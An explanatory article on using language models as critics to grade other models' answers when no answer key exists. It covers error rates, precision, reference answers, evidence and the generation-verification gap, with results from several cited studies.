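# Using a language model to check another model's answers when the correct answer is not known

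## What a critic is and what it means to have no answer key

Suppose a language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to text) produces a ten-step solution to a physics problem whose correct answer nobody knows. Someone gives the problem and the solution to a second language model and asks whether the solution is right. The second model writes a page of reasoning and concludes that the solution is wrong because step six has a sign error. This objection may be correct, or it may be the second model's own mistake, and nobody can look up the answer to find out.

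A critic is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer and decides whether the answer, or one step of it, is correct. This decision is called the verdict. Most critics also write a critique, giving the reasons for the verdict and any errors the critic reports. A verdict can be right even when the critique is wrong, as when a critic rejects a wrong answer because of an error that isn't there. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists graders, examiners, verifiers and reward models among the many names for this role.

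Ground truth is an independent standard of correctness: an answer key, a trusted human label, or a formal proof checker. A reference answer is only the answer the critic is given to compare with. It may come from a person or a model, and it may be wrong. Even Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of 2,500 very hard questions, has some wrong official answers. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic re-check of the exam, reports that models' scores on items with a faulty question or answer rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after revision, which means that much of the apparent model error on those items was caused by mistakes in the exam.

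### Answers, steps and comparisons

A critic can judge whether the final answer is right, whether each step is right, or which of two answers is better. A critic that is good at one of these tasks isn't necessarily good at the others.

A solution can reach the right number through a lucky guess, a memorised result, or two mistakes that cancel. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 step-by-step solutions from three leading models to 79 of the physics questions. Of these, 130 had no errors, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 had the right final answer but a false step on the way. So nearly one in six of the right answers came from a solution with a false step, and a critic that checks only the final answer will pass all 24. Process reward models, which score every step, exist partly for this reason.

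Judging steps is harder for people too. In a pilot for the same study, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43% on which step contained the first error.

Comparing two answers often suits tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summaries. But when a question has a correct answer, both candidates may be wrong and the critic will still pick one. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model's comparisons can also contradict its scores. The model may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

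### Where the practice came from

Early critics were trained with an answer key. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school math problems, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a model (a "verifier") to predict the mark. On new problems, the verifier ranked 100 solutions and the system returned the top one, which improved results about as much as making the solving model 30 times bigger. The method had two problems that became worries in later work. Solutions with flawed reasoning were marked correct if they reached the right number, and performance began to drop beyond about 400 candidates, apparently because a larger search found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and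 colleagues (2022) used a critic to help human raters. People checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. The team treated detecting that an answer has a flaw, stating the flaw, and judging whether a stated flaw is real as separate tasks. Their measurements indicated that even large models may detect flaws that they do not state.

The other line of work used language models in place of human labellers. Until then, chatbots had been trained on people's comparisons of pairs of replies, typically tens of thousands of pairs. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a language model compare replies for harmlessness, guided by about ten written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) then compared AI labels with human ones directly. Human evaluators preferred summaries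 from a model trained on AI labels to those from a baseline trained on neither kind of label 71% of the time, against 73% for a model trained on human labels. They were evenly split when they compared the two trained models with each other. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this method substitutes an AI's probability of preferring one reply for a human's, and that any bias or overconfidence in the AI passes into the training. All of this evidence concerns preferences, and a model that shares people's preferences in summaries may still miss a false step in a proof.

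Researchers first replaced human labels to save money. As models improved, people also became less able to supply the labels. A bright middle-school student could solve every problem in Cobbe and colleagues' set, so almost anyone could mark the answers. By July 2025 models were scoring at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in August 2026, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records, OpenAI released results from a single model on ten open research problems. Few people can mark work like that, and they are slow. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions in its second round, and would need them again for every new system. Checking by hand also costs more as the written reasoning gets longer and tasks take more steps, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point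 out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

Expert labels can be poor. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid test claims among them whose status they already knew, and the specialists got 60.8% of these right. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the errors. A single claim can take hours to verify, and a report may contain hundreds. When the specialists audited verdicts and evidence that AI agents had prepared, their accuracy rose over four rounds to 90.9%. People seem to be better at settling a specific dispute than at labelling a claim from scratch.

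### Ways of lacking a key

"No answer key" can mean that a key exists but the critic can't see it. Researchers test critics this way because they need the key to count the critic's errors. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Humanity's Last Exam as a stand-in for questions that nobody has answered. This method assumes that a critic behaves the same way on unanswered questions as on exam questions. The researchers compared the critic's accuracy on the exam with its accuracy on 30 answered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found similar patterns. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and included no unanswered questions.

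A critic's performance when it can see a trusted answer is a poor guide to its performance without one. Yeadon and colleagues ran eight critics on the same physics solutions with and without the official answer. Seeing the official answer raised the share of solutions with wrong final answers that the critics flagged by 30 percentage points, but brought no improvement when the final answer was right and a step was false. The critics were mostly comparing final answers with the key. The researchers then gave seven of the critics solutions with wrong answers and told them that the wrong answer was the official one. The share flagged fell by 66 points compared with the true key, to well below its level with no key. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a false key, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the critic placed the supposed error in the middle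 of a derivation that had none.

In other cases no key exists yet, because the problem is open. The standard example is the Erdős problems, a collection of over a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A verdict on a proposed solution can still be true or false, but it takes an expert's reading or a formal proof to find out which.

Experts also disagree on some questions, sometimes permanently. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question on metal fatigue because its official answer assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, when one million is equally standard. The First Proof referees could judge novelty and exposition as well as correctness, and could send a flawed proof back for revision instead of rejecting it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such judgments subjective. When competent people would mark the same answer differently,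 someone has to decide whose standard to use before anyone can say that a critic made an error.

Some mathematical proofs can be checked without a critic. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker verifies every step mechanically, which supplies the ground truth. The ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 all came with Lean certificates. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems in which a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The system accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to the trusted one and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

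A person must still check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and Bloom reviewed by hand each statement that the pair had translated by machine. Lean's library must also contain the definitions needed to state the conjecture. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, often because the argument depends on published results that nobody has yet put into Lean. Fields outside mathematics and software seldom have anything comparable.

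### Counting a critic's errors

A false acceptance occurs when a critic calls a wrong answer correct, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic calls correct. A false rejection occurs when a critic calls a correct answer wrong, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the critic calls wrong. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is what someone about to rely on an accepted answer wants to know.

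Precision depends on both the critic and the share of the model's answers that are correct. Suppose 20% of the answers are correct, and the critic accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 of all answers are correct and accepted, and 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 are wrong and accepted. Precision is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%, so more than half of the answers this fairly good critic accepts are wrong. If 80% of the answers were correct and the critic stayed the same, precision would be 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%.

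In general, if *p* is the share of correct answers, *a* the share of correct answers that the critic accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate:

precision = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *a*/*f*, which is 3 for this critic. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, and odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1. Reaching 90% precision when only 20% of answers are correct would require a multiplier of 36, so a critic that accepts 90% of correct answers could accept at most 2.5% of wrong ones.

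Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when most answers are correct or most are wrong. With 20% of answers correct, the critic in the example has an accuracy of 74%, while a critic that rejects everything unread scores 80%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The example critic scores (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 whatever the mix of answers, and rejecting everything scores 0.50, the same as tossing a coin. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

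The table follows one critic, with its two error rates fixed, through four mixes of answers.

| Share of answers correct | Precision | Share of rejected answers that were correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1% | 71% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 43% | 3% | 74% | 80% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 75% | 13% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 92% | 36% | 86% | 80% | 0.58 |

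When most answers are right, a critic's rejections are less reliable than its approvals. In the bottom row, more than a third of the rejected answers were correct.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for using that measure to compare models. A critic multiplies the true gap between two models by *a* − *f*, so with these rates a real gap of ten points shows up as six, and balanced accuracy rises and falls with *a* − *f*. They object to precision because it shifts with the mix of correct and incorrect answers. That objection seems right for comparing models, but the shift is what matters to someone deciding whether to use a particular answer, and balanced accuracy doesn't show it. The critics that Yeadon and colleagues tested had an average balanced accuracy of 0.637 at telling faulty solutions from sound ones with the answer withheld, and 0.796 with it shown.

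Nie and colleagues give a real example of the top half of the table. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, simply to judge whether answers to 500 exam questions were correct. It accepted 91% of the correct answers, but only 13% of the answers it accepted were correct (its precision). Their percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers, also 13%, were correct, so an acceptance carried almost no information. Their most precise critic combined two models and several rounds of checks, accepted an answer only if all agreed, and reached 40% precision. It also rejected three quarters of the correct answers, and its accuracy of 85.4% was slightly below the 87% that would result from rejecting every answer.

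Precision was lower on questions that were really unsolved. People were able to check 91 of the answers that passed a multi-stage critic of this kind, and 10 were correct. Precision would fall anyway because correct answers are rarer on such questions, but the critic also failed to catch references to works that do not exist.

In the largest trial of this sort on open mathematics, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). They could not read 700 attempted solutions, so they used the agent's built-in critic to filter them, and it passed 212. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of those and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, a precision of 31.5%. But 50 of the 63 solved a misread version of the problem,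 often a trivial one, so only 13 of the 200, or 6.5%, solved the problem Erdős meant. A Lean proof would not have helped with those 50, because they were correct solutions to the wrong problem. The team graded only what the critic had passed, so nobody knows how many correct solutions it rejected.

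## Judging an answer by solving the problem again

The most direct way for a critic to judge an answer is to solve the problem itself and compare the results. It accepts the answer if the two match and rejects it if they differ, without having to read the other model's reasoning. The critic's own answer serves as the reference, so the verdict can only be as reliable as that answer.

MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations for chatbots, contains an example of this method failing. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answer. It used the right formula but got one sign wrong, and concluded that the points lie on a line and the area is 0. The correct area is 3. A critic that relies on this reference will reject every correct answer and accept any answer with the same mistake. *No Free Labels*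 (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of the 40 reference answers in the benchmark's mathematics and reasoning categories were wrong or inconsistent.

A little algebra shows what to expect from a critic that only compares. Let *s* be the probability that the critic's own answer is right. Let *m* be the probability that a wrong answer matches the critic's answer when the critic is wrong too. Assume for now that the critic's success doesn't depend on whether the answer in front of it is correct. The critic accepts a correct answer exactly when its own is right, and it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake:

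false rejection rate = 1 − *s*

false acceptance rate = (1 − *s*)*m*

With *s* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.25, the critic rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.80/0.05, or 16.

But the average can hide a group of problems on which the verdicts are worthless. Suppose *s* = 0.8 because the critic always solves four fifths of the problems and never solves the rest. Its verdicts are perfect on the problems it solves, but on the others it rejects every correct answer and accepts only wrong ones. Accuracy may not reveal this. If only 10% of the answers to the unsolved problems are correct, the critic's verdicts on them are still 67.5% accurate, because 90% of the answers are wrong and it rejects three quarters of those.

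### Questions the critic gets wrong

Real critics also read the answer they are judging, so they may do better or worse than this model. To find out, Krumdick and colleagues corrected the MT-Bench references by hand and added 160 new questions on business and finance. Specialists wrote these questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered all 200 questions: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B, Yi 1.5 34B and Gemma 2 2B. On the finance questions, GPT-4o got the most right (68%) and Gemma the fewest (35%).

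Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each of the 1,200 responses. They had the human-written reference and could look things up, but could not ask a chatbot. They counted a response as wrong if it contained any mistake. In the labels released with *No Free Labels*, all three analysts marked GPT-4o wrong on a question about a US federal tax return. On a follow-up to a question about the risk of a two-stock portfolio, one marked it wrong and two were not sure. The team dropped the 13% of cases where, as in the second example, the analysts reached no consensus or agreed only that they were unsure.

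Every model except Gemma, which did not reliably follow the required format, then acted as a critic. In one task the critic judged a single response, and in the other it chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. It compared each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if its choice changed. Each verdict was the majority of five runs. The critic worked either without a reference answer or with one that was its own answer, the human-written answer, a deliberately wrong answer, or an answer to a different question.

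Each critic had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate its verdicts on questions it got right from those on questions it got wrong. The table shows how closely the critics agreed with the analysts on the paired task, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Critic | Own answer right: no reference | Own answer right: own reference | Own answer right: human reference | Own answer wrong: no reference | Own answer wrong: own reference | Own answer wrong: human reference |
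|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

When GPT-4o judged answers using its own answer as the reference, it scored 0.78 on questions it had got right and 0.14 on questions it had got wrong. The 95% interval around 0.14 includes zero, so on those questions GPT-4o may have been no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong one. These figures come from the first version of the paper. An April 2026 revision reports 0.86 and 0.16, a slightly wider gap. GPT-4o's score over all questions was 0.64 in the first version, which doesn't show that its verdicts were good on some questions and near-random on others.

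With the human reference, GPT-4o reached 0.80 on the questions it had got wrong, which suggests that it had graded them poorly because it lacked the answer, not because they were harder to grade. The analysts worked from the same reference, though, so some of their agreement with the critic comes from sharing it, and a mistake in the reference would mislead both. This objection doesn't apply to the gap between 0.78 and 0.14, because the critic had no human reference in either case.

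The paired task also gives a cleaner comparison. Kappa depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, and single responses to hard questions are more often wrong. Pairs avoid this problem because each contains exactly one correct response. The single-response results mostly show the same pattern. GPT-4o with its own reference scored 0.52 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.24 on the others.

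### Right, wrong and irrelevant references

The quality of the reference answer can matter more than the strength of the critic. When judging single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for the much stronger GPT-4o with its own reference and 0.48 for GPT-4o with none. When judging pairs of responses, Qwen with a human reference reached 0.56, ahead of GPT-4o with no reference (0.47) but behind GPT-4o with its own (0.64).

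The reference has to be right, but it can come from a model. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, according to the analysts. Human references gave a kappa of 0.69 and the checked GPT-4o answers 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. References from unrelated questions gave 0.50, no reference gave 0.46, and wrong references, which were human answers edited to reach a false conclusion in the same style, gave 0.21. The wrong references made critics reject correct answers, as the simple model predicts, while the unrelated ones did little harm. Occasionally a critic identified the reference as wrong and still judged the response correctly. Yeadon and colleagues found similar harm when they gave critics false official answers to physics questions.

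So a team can have a model write the references and people check them, which takes one check per question instead of one per response. In this study, that would have been 200 checks instead of 1,200. This approach still requires someone who can tell whether the reference is right, and for an open problem there may be no such person.

Comparing a response with a reference also takes some skill. When the researchers replaced the critic with programs that picked whichever response looked more like the human reference, the best program reached a kappa of 0.38 on pairs, while the weakest language model, given the same reference, reached 0.50.

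A critic with no trusted reference might try to improve its own by solving the problem many times and taking the most common answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026), a small model attempted 441 hard geometry problems 16 times each. At least one attempt reached the correct number on 68.9% of the problems, but the most common number was correct on only 33.6%. The most common number was correct on about 70% of the problems where the correct number appeared at least three times, and on none where it appeared only once or twice. Repetition removes occasional mistakes, but when the model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, it produces a wrong reference that many attempts agree on.

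### Judging from the final value alone

In the finance study, the critics could read the whole response, so they may have relied on more than their own solutions. Yue and Qu also ran a test in which the critic saw only a geometry problem, a description of the figure in words, and one proposed value, with no working. They point out that this amounts to asking the critic to solve the problem again.

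Yue and Qu required a critic to prefer the correct value to a wrong one 70% of the time and to be right in 85% of its high-confidence rejections. GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller of two critics, failed both requirements, with 69.6% and 80.4%. They then tried GPT-5.4 on a separate set of 125 pairs. It gave the correct value the better verdict in 85 pairs and tied in 26, or 78.4% if a tie counts as half, which met the first requirement. By coincidence, 78.4% of its high-confidence rejections were also right, which fell short of the second.

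The 78.4% means that about a fifth of the answers GPT-5.4 confidently rejected were correct. Yue and Qu conclude from it that GPT-5.4 confidently rejects about a fifth of correct answers, but that is a different percentage, which the paper doesn't report and which could be much smaller. If GPT-5.4 had confidently rejected 37 values, 8 of them correct, its rejections would be 78.4% right, and it would have rejected only 8 of the 125 correct values, or 6%. If it had confidently rejected all 125 wrong values, the same 78.4% would imply that it also rejected about 34 correct ones, or about 28%.

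Accuracy was again below average on the hard problems. On problems where only one of the 16 attempts had found the correct value, GPT-5.4 scored 35.3% on pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A critic that compares each answer with its own would behave like this if it often made the same mistake as the solver, because it would prefer the wrong value that matched its own.

A different GPT-5.4 critic in the same study read the derivations and was told to grade the steps without solving the problem again. It accepted 12 of 195 derivations that ended in the correct number and none of 195 that ended in a wrong one. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, including all 12 acceptances. Most of the derivations that reached the correct number seem to have been unsound. The critic therefore rejected both derivations in most pairs, which made it nearly useless for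 choosing between numbers. About 12% of its rejections depended on facts about the figure that the written description left open, so reading the steps more carefully would not have settled them.

### Evidence in place of an answer key

A critic can fail because it can't do the reasoning or because it lacks a fact. The statement of a mathematics problem normally determines the answer, so a reference answer saves the critic work but adds no information. When the question is about a document, the critic may not have the text that the answer depends on.

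*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of a critic missing an error because it lacked a fact. A user wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey on top of a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. A critic that was given only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same critic was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

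The reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no figures. A critic that sees only the reply has the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts, however capable it is. Information theory calls the general result the data-processing inequality. If *C* is whether the answer is correct, *X* is everything the critic has to go on and *V* is its verdict, then

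*I*(*C*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *X*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing *X* more cleverly can't add information about *C* that *X* lacks. What a model learned in training counts as part of what it has to go on, which is why critics can often judge general knowledge without a source, though not reliably.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of giving critics the source, using claims labeled by whether the source supports them. Three critics had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive critic cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest with the source scored far higher than the most expensive without it. On one test, critics given only the most relevant 11% of the source text kept 98% of their ability to find errors.

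Evidence can partly replace an answer key, because it lets the critic work out the answer or at least see that a claim contradicts the record. The same team had two models answer HaluEval questions. The models got 32% and 45% right with no supporting material, and 93% and 95% with all of it. A critic with the same material could presumably solve most of those questions again and compare its answers with the ones it is checking. But the critic must still read the evidence correctly, and a balanced accuracy of 0.795 leaves many errors. Someone must also find the right evidence. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

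For some tasks, the evidence helps a critic more than a reference answer does. Many different summaries of a news article can be good, and a critic given one of them may treat every difference from it as an error. When Kumar and colleagues gave critics only a correct reference summary, balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 with neither the summary nor the article. Giving critics the summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

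Even for factual questions, an answer key can be incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that exact matching against a list of accepted answers rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. They built a grader that accepts any answer matching the list and checks the rest against facts from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so that a wrong answer can't bias the search towards text that seems to support it. On new questions, its balanced error (the average of its error rates on correct and wrong answers) was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best grader that used only the list. It rejected fewer correct answers (an error rate of 0.082, against 0.198) but accepted more wrong ones (0.073, against 0.027).

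A critic that lacks the evidence can make answers worse than they would be with no critic. Kumar and colleagues let models revise their answers using a critic's reports. On tasks with explicit constraints, such as a word limit, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70% when the critic had not seen the task. Telling the model to revise, with no critic, raised the share to 87%, and giving it a true list of its failures raised it to 90%. Hiding the whole task is artificial, but a critic that saw the user's request without the constraints lowered the share nearly as much. Revision also made answers worse on question answering, where the critic saw the question and lacked only the source. On arithmetic, the loss was within noise. The team wrote down 83 predictions before the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met their numerical targets, so the measurements deserve more trust than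 the theory behind them.

### Failing to solve and failing to grade

Krumdick and colleagues compare a critic without a reference answer to a student grading an exam that the student could not pass. Their results show that critics grade badly on the questions they get wrong, and that giving them the right answer mostly fixes this. The results don't show that a critic must be able to solve a problem to grade answers to it.

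"Could not answer" here means that the model's one recorded answer was wrong. A model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt, and each critic had five runs to reason toward a verdict. The critic could probably solve some of the questions in the "wrong" columns some of the time.

With no reference answer, all five critics still scored above chance on pairs from those questions, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. They may have solved the question on a later attempt, noticed a mistake in the response, or preferred the better-written answer, which a stronger model would more often have produced. The study can't separate these explanations, and only noticing a mistake would count as grading without solving.

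Giving the critics their own wrong answers as references lowered the score on pairs for all five. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.28 to 0.14. If critics could only judge an answer by solving the problem again, giving them their own solutions should have made little difference. The drop suggests that the references made the critics rely less on whatever other methods they had been using. Each drop is small compared with its margin of error, so this is only weak evidence.

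Solving a problem correctly isn't enough to grade other answers to it well, either. When GPT-4o graded single responses to questions it had answered correctly, its kappa with the analysts' grades was only 0.52 with its own answer as the reference and 0.59 with the human one. The analysts failed a response for any mistake, and a model that has the right conclusion can still miss a false statement in the reasoning before it.

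The larger gap is that neither experiment tested how well a critic does when it looks for a flaw in an answer without first producing its own. The researchers told the finance critics, which were models from 2024, to grade correctness rather than look for a specific error. The geometry critics that judged only a final value had no working to search. For some problems, it is clearly possible to reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. There is no formula in ordinary roots for the solutions of *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0, but anyone can show that *x* = 2 isn't one of them, because 32 − 2 − 1 is 29.

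## Judging an answer by finding an error in it

A critic can also reject an answer by showing that something in it is false. Suppose a model claims that *x* = 3 solves *x*³ − 2*x* − 20 = 0. Substituting 3 for *x* gives 27 − 6 − 20 = 1 on the left side, so the claim is wrong. The critic can show this without finding the true root, which is about 2.96.

The substitution is a witness of error, meaning a specific, checkable demonstration that an answer is wrong. Other witnesses include a counterexample to a claimed theorem, an invalid step in a derivation, and an input that crashes a program.

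Some answers contain too little detail for a critic to find an error without solving the problem itself. Suppose a model's whole answer is that the 10,000th prime number is 104,723. That number is prime and about the right size, but it is the 9,999th prime. To find that out, the critic has to count the primes. If the model had shown its working, the critic could have checked it for errors.

### The argument that checking is easier than solving

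Checking two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them is much easier than finding them. Many people expect reasoning in general to work the same way, so that a critic can recognise a bad answer even if it couldn't have produced a good one. This expectation depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail.

One assumption behind this method is that a wrong answer contains an error that a critic can show from a small part of it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a field of tasks witness-admitting if its incorrect answers have witnesses, or evidence of error, that someone can verify by reading only a local excerpt of the answer. Much of mathematics and programming fits this description. Omissions fit it less well. A proof may leave out a case even though every line is true, and to confirm the omission someone must check that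 the rest of the proof doesn't cover the case. Unsupported facts are harder still. If a report gives the wrong date for a treaty, the rest of the page may be consistent with that date, so the witness has to come from another source.

The critic must also be able to find the error. Proof of an error can be very hard to find even when it is easy to check. Suppose a model says a sudoku has no solution when it has one. A completed grid would refute the claim at once, but the critic has to solve the sudoku to produce it. Critics also overlook errors in the text of an answer, and then accept the wrong answer.

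Finally, someone must be able to tell a real error from a false accusation. Otherwise the critic's accusation is as unchecked as the answer itself. Marro and colleagues give this job to a verifier, either a person or a model, which examines the accusation within a fixed budget and upholds it, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. They require the verifier to be sound, which means that it never upholds a false accusation. An answer with an upheld accusation is then wrong, but an answer without one may still be wrong too. Soundness is an assumption, however, and a real verifier that is persuaded by a false accusation will throw out a correct answer.

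### The generation-verification gap

Researchers often measure the benefit of checking by how much better a solver's answers become when a critic filters them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap for a solver *S* and a critic *C* as

gap(*S*, *C*) = *J*(*S* filtered by *C*) − *J*(*S*)

where *J* is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct. Their full definition also lets the critic's scores give answers more or less weight instead of discarding some. If the critic simply accepts or rejects, the gap on one question is the precision minus the share of answers that were correct to begin with. With *p* for that share, *a* for the share of correct answers that the critic accepts and *f* for its false acceptance rate:

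gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *f*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the first worked example of precision, the critic raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 43%, a gap of 23 points. The gap can only be small when the solver is already right nearly every time, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Going from 90% to 95% correct is a gap of 5 points and a relative gap of 50%.

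The formula gives a positive gap whenever the critic accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A critic that just solves the problem again will usually produce a positive gap too, so the gap doesn't show that checking is easier than solving. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports positive gaps on three test sets from taking a model's most common answer, which doesn't involve looking for errors.

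The size of the gap varies a lot with the task. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers to 3,610 trivia questions. The largest model they report in detail, Qwen-2 72B, answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. On four-by-four sudokus, the same model solved 9%, and filtering raised the share correct to 26%. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on the sudokus. Checking a grid is simple but takes some reasoning, which the smaller models apparently couldn't do.

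*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a later and wider study, supports this finding with tests of 37 models on nine sets of problems. The gains from checking were highest for sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle) and two sets of school and competition mathematics. They were lower for common sense, general knowledge and science questions, where a critic needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

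Gains were also lower for multiplying matrices. There is a shortcut for checking whether *AB* = *C*, which is to pick a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For large *n* × *n* matrices, this takes on the order of *n*² steps instead of the usual *n*³, and it detects a wrong *C* at least half the time. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower gains to the lack of any such shortcut, but the models may not have used it, or the matrices may have been too small for it to help.

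Verifier gain is the critic's precision, pooled over all questions, minus the solver's accuracy. Pooling can make a critic look more useful than it is. Suppose a solver nearly always succeeds on half the questions and nearly always fails on the rest, and the critic accepts every answer to the easy questions and a few random answers to the hard ones. Precision is close to 100%, a gain of almost 50 points. But if the solver keeps trying until the critic accepts, it will still get nearly all the hard questions wrong. In practice, across 144 pairings of solver and critic, verifier gain did track how much the solver improved when allowed up to ten tries.

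Checking may also help with factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes controlled experiments with invented facts, in which a gap between recognising a fact and recalling it appeared only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. Similarly, a person can sometimes recognise a name without being able to recall it.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, gain little from checking their answers again. Lu and colleagues searched the models' working for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its answer has probably removed most of the errors it can detect.

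### What makes an error hard to find

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

On harder problems, the critics rejected more correct answers, but their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. This seems to be because critics often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they may not have looked for an error in the answer even when they could have. According to another model that read the critiques, 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems contained a mistake in the critic's own solution.

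The solver's strength mattered most when its answer was wrong. On mathematics, the Qwen2.5-72B critic rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The problems were the same in both cases, and every solver had got each of them wrong at least once. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other superficial mistakes. Strong solvers tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A critic that stays the same will therefore catch fewer errors as solvers improve, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use critics on the best available models.

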